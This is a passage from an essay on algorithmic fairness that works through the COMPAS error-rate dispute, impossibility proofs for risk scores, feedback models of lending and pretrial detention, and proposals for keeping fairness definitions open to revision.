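In groups of 1,000 each, that means 200 mistaken flags among the 500 people in group A who did not reoffend, and 120 among the 700 in group B. Lowering group A's rate to 17% would make the tool's results differ between the groups in another way. To keep its flags equally reliable, the tool would have to miss 74% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% in group B. If it still missed 40% in both groups, its flags would have to be right 78% of the time in group A, compared with 60% in group B.

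In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. But the identity doesn't fully explain the size of the gap. The p/(1 − p) term is 63% larger for Black defendants, but the 1 − FNR term is also 38% larger, because at ProPublica's cutoff COMPAS flagged more of the Black defendants who did reoffend. A different cutoff would change the gap. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance at a higher one.

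### A proof for any risk score

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions for a score. It should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not.

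A few lines of algebra show why this rarely works. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives x − y = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, x must be 1 and y must be 0, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can be met only if the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. They note that the result applies to human decision-makers as well as software.

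### Why the proofs don't choose a metric

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend any of the conditions. A proof can rule out a combination of metrics, but it can't establish how serious the consequences of each mistake are.

Chouldechova makes those consequences concrete with a simple sentencing rule, in which high-risk defendants get the longest permitted penalty and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is

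(longest − shortest) × (FPR in one group − FPR in the other)

If the penalties were 12 months and 2 months, COMPAS's false positive rates would give Black defendants an average of 2.1 extra months. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A false positive in those courts may mean an unnecessary appointment with a counsellor, and the group with more false positives may be better off.

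Mathematicians could find the rule that does the least total harm if somebody first said how bad each mistake is. Putting a number on each mistake relies on the quantifiability assumption that Hutchinson and colleagues criticise. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio is k, the least harmful rule flags everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 28% at the low estimate and about 6% at the high one, so two officials with the same data could justify flagging very different numbers of people.

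### The ripple effect as an equation

Both proofs treat the base rates as fixed, although the decisions can change them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this for bank loans. The model has four steps, shown below with illustrative numbers.

1. Each applicant has a credit score x, and a person with that score repays with probability ρ(x).
2. The bank earns 1 unit if the borrower repays and loses 4 if not, so it profits on average only from people who are more than 80% likely to repay.
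3. The borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. The expected change is Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)), which is positive when the chance of repayment is above two thirds.
4. The average change for the whole group is Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x), where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan.

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 are 90% likely to repay a loan, 30 are 75% likely and 50 are 50% likely. If the bank lends first to the people most likely to repay, the results are as follows.

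| Share of the group that gets loans | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +16.1 |
| 80% | +4.9 |
| 100% | −2.6 |

A bank that wants only profit lends to 20% of the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity would make it lend to both groups at the same rate, and if the disadvantaged group is small, the bank will choose a rate that suits the larger one. A shared rate of 50% helps the disadvantaged group. A rate of 80% leaves the group worse off than profit-seeking would, and a rate above 93% lowers the group's average score because so many people default.

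Requiring the bank to lend to an equal share of the people in each group who would repay is often safer, but Liu and colleagues found cases in which it leads to fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than maximizing profit does. So neither metric is always better. They also show that fairness rules help in more situations if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group can repay.

Another option they suggest is to raise the group's scores as far as possible without losing more than a set amount of profit. In the example, lending to 50% would cut the bank's profit on this group from 10 units to 2.5.

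The model requires strong assumptions. Somebody must know how likely people are to repay and how a loan changes their prospects. The credit score has to capture everything relevant, so that people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group. A rise in the score also has to mean that a person's life has improved. The basic version assumes that a rejection does no harm, and the model covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that over longer periods, changes in the economy may matter more than the bank's decisions.

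### Fairer loans that also help the bank

"Performative prediction" is a more general way to describe such feedback. The ordinary error R(f) averages a model's mistakes over a fixed population. In performative prediction, the population depends on the model:

R_post(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from D(f)

D(f) is the population after people have used f and reacted to it. For the invented housing model, D(f) would include tenants who have learned to write "flood".

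Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use this approach to ask when a fairer lending rule turns out better for everyone. They find the rule that minimises

(1 − λ) × the bank's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness. In their main experiments, unfairness means the rejection rate of the worse-off group. They simulated 500,000 applicants using American credit data, with Black applicants as the disadvantaged group, and let the scores change after each decision. A bank that ignored fairness would lend to Black applicants with scores above about 655.

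| Score gain after repayment (a default costs 150 points) | λ below which a fairer rule wins | Cutoff for Black applicants at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

For any λ below the figure in the middle column, some fairer rule was at least as good for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. The cutoff for white applicants did not change. The bank can gain from lending to people just below its old cutoff because some repay and become profitable customers. It can turn away those who default, but the default still harms them.

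The result changes if unfairness is defined as the gap between the groups' rejection rates. The best rule then also rejects more white applicants, and in the simulation the bank did best by ignoring fairness altogether.

In an extreme case where scores could fall after a default but never rise, Black applicants' average ability to repay fell as the bank lent to more of them. Yet the lending rule became more accurate, because the bank correctly rejected people whom its earlier loans had made less able to repay. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy after the rule was adopted would have counted this as progress.

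Valdrighi and colleagues model a single round, assume the credit records are accurate and use simplified rules for how scores change. They also warn against concluding that fairness is worthwhile only when it is profitable. Their work shows that a trade-off found in old data can disappear once a model is in use, but not how often this happens at real banks.

### Putting institutions into the model

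Unlike a lending model, which has one decision-maker, a court has many people who react to one another. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) propose using system dynamics, a method for drawing and calculating feedback loops and delays. They treat society as a system in which the beliefs of people and organisations shape what they build, and what they build then changes their beliefs. In the community-based version, the people a machine learning system affects help draw the loops.

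An invented example shows what this could add to a pretrial tool. A county makes 1,000 arrests a month for reasons unrelated to jail. Judges detain a share d of the people arrested, and a share k of those detained lose a job or home and get arrested again as a result. Once the numbers settle, monthly arrests A satisfy

A = 1,000 + kdA, so A = 1,000/(1 − kd)

If k is 10%, cutting detention from 40% to 20% reduces arrests from 1,042 to 1,020 a month. A test set of past cases would not measure this benefit, because the arrests in it are fixed.

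The hard part is finding k. A county could estimate it by comparing similar defendants who appeared before strict and lenient judges, but only if it has already thought of the loop. Martin and colleagues accept that nobody's account of a social problem is complete, so they want to combine the accounts of many people. A defendant's sister may know that people lose their jobs after three days in jail, even if no official has recorded it. Combining accounts adds such information to the model, but someone still decides which accounts to include.

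### Formal work as diagnosis

Abebe and colleagues defend more modest uses of computing than replacing political decisions, which critics sometimes treat as the purpose of a formula. Researchers can use computing as a diagnostic, to measure a social problem precisely without offering to solve it. They can use it as a "formalizer", since defining a problem explicitly affects which responses people consider. Computing can also draw new public attention to an old problem.

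The COMPAS dispute supports this defence. ProPublica's table was a diagnosis, and it gave defendants and their lawyers figures they could use. Chouldechova's identity then made a vague charge of bias precise, which showed that two groups of critics wanted incompatible things. It also gives a county good reason to distrust any vendor who promises a tool that is fair by every measure. These uses did not require hard-coding a definition of fairness into a court's software.

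People may mistake the part of a problem that researchers can measure for the whole problem. For example, a public argument about COMPAS's error rates can leave out why so many people are arrested and jailed.

### Do limits on models bind a whole court?

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that a trade-off between two formulas need not be a trade-off between the values behind them. Researchers often say that fairness costs accuracy because a fairness rule restricts the choice of models. If H is the set of all available models and H_C the subset that meets the rule, then

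lowest error in H_C ≥ lowest error in H

Many models can be about equally accurate while treating groups quite differently, so a developer may find a fairer one with almost no loss of accuracy.

Fazelpour gives three reasons why a fairness rule that lowers accuracy on paper may not lower it in practice. One is that the recorded outcome may be wrong. Suppose 60% of each group in Broward County had committed new crimes, but police caught 85% of the Black offenders and 65% of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51% and 39%, which are the rates they do show. Arrest data can't show whether this happened. If it did, some of the accuracy lost to a fairness rule would only be accuracy in predicting whom police arrest.

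A model with a lower benchmark score can also lead to better decisions when it works alongside people. Suppose a court has 100 cases, 20 of them unusual. One model gets 88 right. A second gets only 82 right, including 74 of the 80 ordinary cases, but it reliably identifies the unusual ones and passes them to a judge, who gets 18 of the 20 right. A court using the second model this way makes 92 correct decisions, four more than a court that always follows the first.

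The last reason is that effects change over time, as in the lending models. Fazelpour also cites research finding that hiring for diversity can hurt the performance of a very uniform team but improve the performance of a team that is already somewhat mixed.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats a curve of accuracy against fairness as fixed. The impossibility results still hold, because they apply to any imperfect decision about groups with different base rates, including one that a judge makes with a tool's help. If the judge and the tool work together better, they make fewer mistakes, but they can't give both groups the same rate of every kind of mistake.

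### Changing what a flag leads to

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that researchers are stuck because they study one decision in isolation. Green calls this approach "formal algorithmic fairness" and wants to replace it with a "substantive" kind that would judge a reform by whether it reduces social hierarchy and injustice. On this view, a county should ask why the groups' base rates differ and why so much depends on a risk score before it asks how to divide the errors between them.

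Chouldechova's penalty formula shows that the harm from unequal error rates depends on what a flag leads to. With penalties of 12 months and 2 months, the gap in false positive rates added an average of 2.1 months to Black defendants' penalties. With penalties of 3 months and 2 months, the same gap would add about six days. If a flag led only to a text message about the next hearing, the gap would do them almost no harm, although the proof would still hold. Reducing the difference in base rates would also weaken the conflict between fairness metrics. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Somerstep and colleagues that common fairness metrics can become compatible once a model includes the effects of decisions.

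Green's approach is the most promising way around the impossibility results, but it is slow and partly outside a court's control. A judge can't change a county's schools or policing before a bail hearing. People also disagree about what reduces hierarchy. Kentucky's bail law, which may have helped Black defendants while widening the racial gap, could count as a success or a failure, and Green's approach makes that choice explicit without settling it.

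### Can a definition stay open to revision?

Modellers can add any part of the context that they can name and measure, including judges' overrides, borrowers' later credit scores and the effect of jail on future arrests. This answers much of the framing and ripple effect critiques. The formalism trap is harder to avoid because, as Selbst and colleagues point out, software keeps applying one definition of fairness after people's views of it have changed.

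Laws fix definitions too, but legislatures can amend them. Definitions in software could be amended the same way. A county could publish its definition of fairness, let defence lawyers and residents propose changes, and require a new vote every two years. Some of this is easy to build. In the lending model of Valdrighi and colleagues, for example, people could change λ in seconds.

Residents would still be choosing among options that someone else defined. Raising λ gives more weight to the rejection rate, but no value of λ accounts for a borrower's humiliation or debt. Residents would need the power to change which factors the model includes, as well as how much weight each one gets.

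The old definition also affects the evidence for the new one. If a court jails everyone above a certain score, opponents of that cutoff lack the data that could prove them right. The county could collect some of that data by releasing a few borderline defendants at random, although many people would object to deciding anyone's freedom by chance.

Officials may not wait for the evidence. Dane County adopted its risk score before the final results of its own trial were in. A review date is therefore weak protection unless someone outside the court can enforce it. A revision process that only vendors and officials use would also leave the people being scored no better off.

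Revising a formula works when people disagree about which formula to use and have a fair chance to change it. It works less well when they object to using any formula, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did when it opposed treating welfare applicants as suspects. A county could allow for that objection by having the tool expire unless officials vote to renew it. Opponents could then end its use without proposing a better formula.
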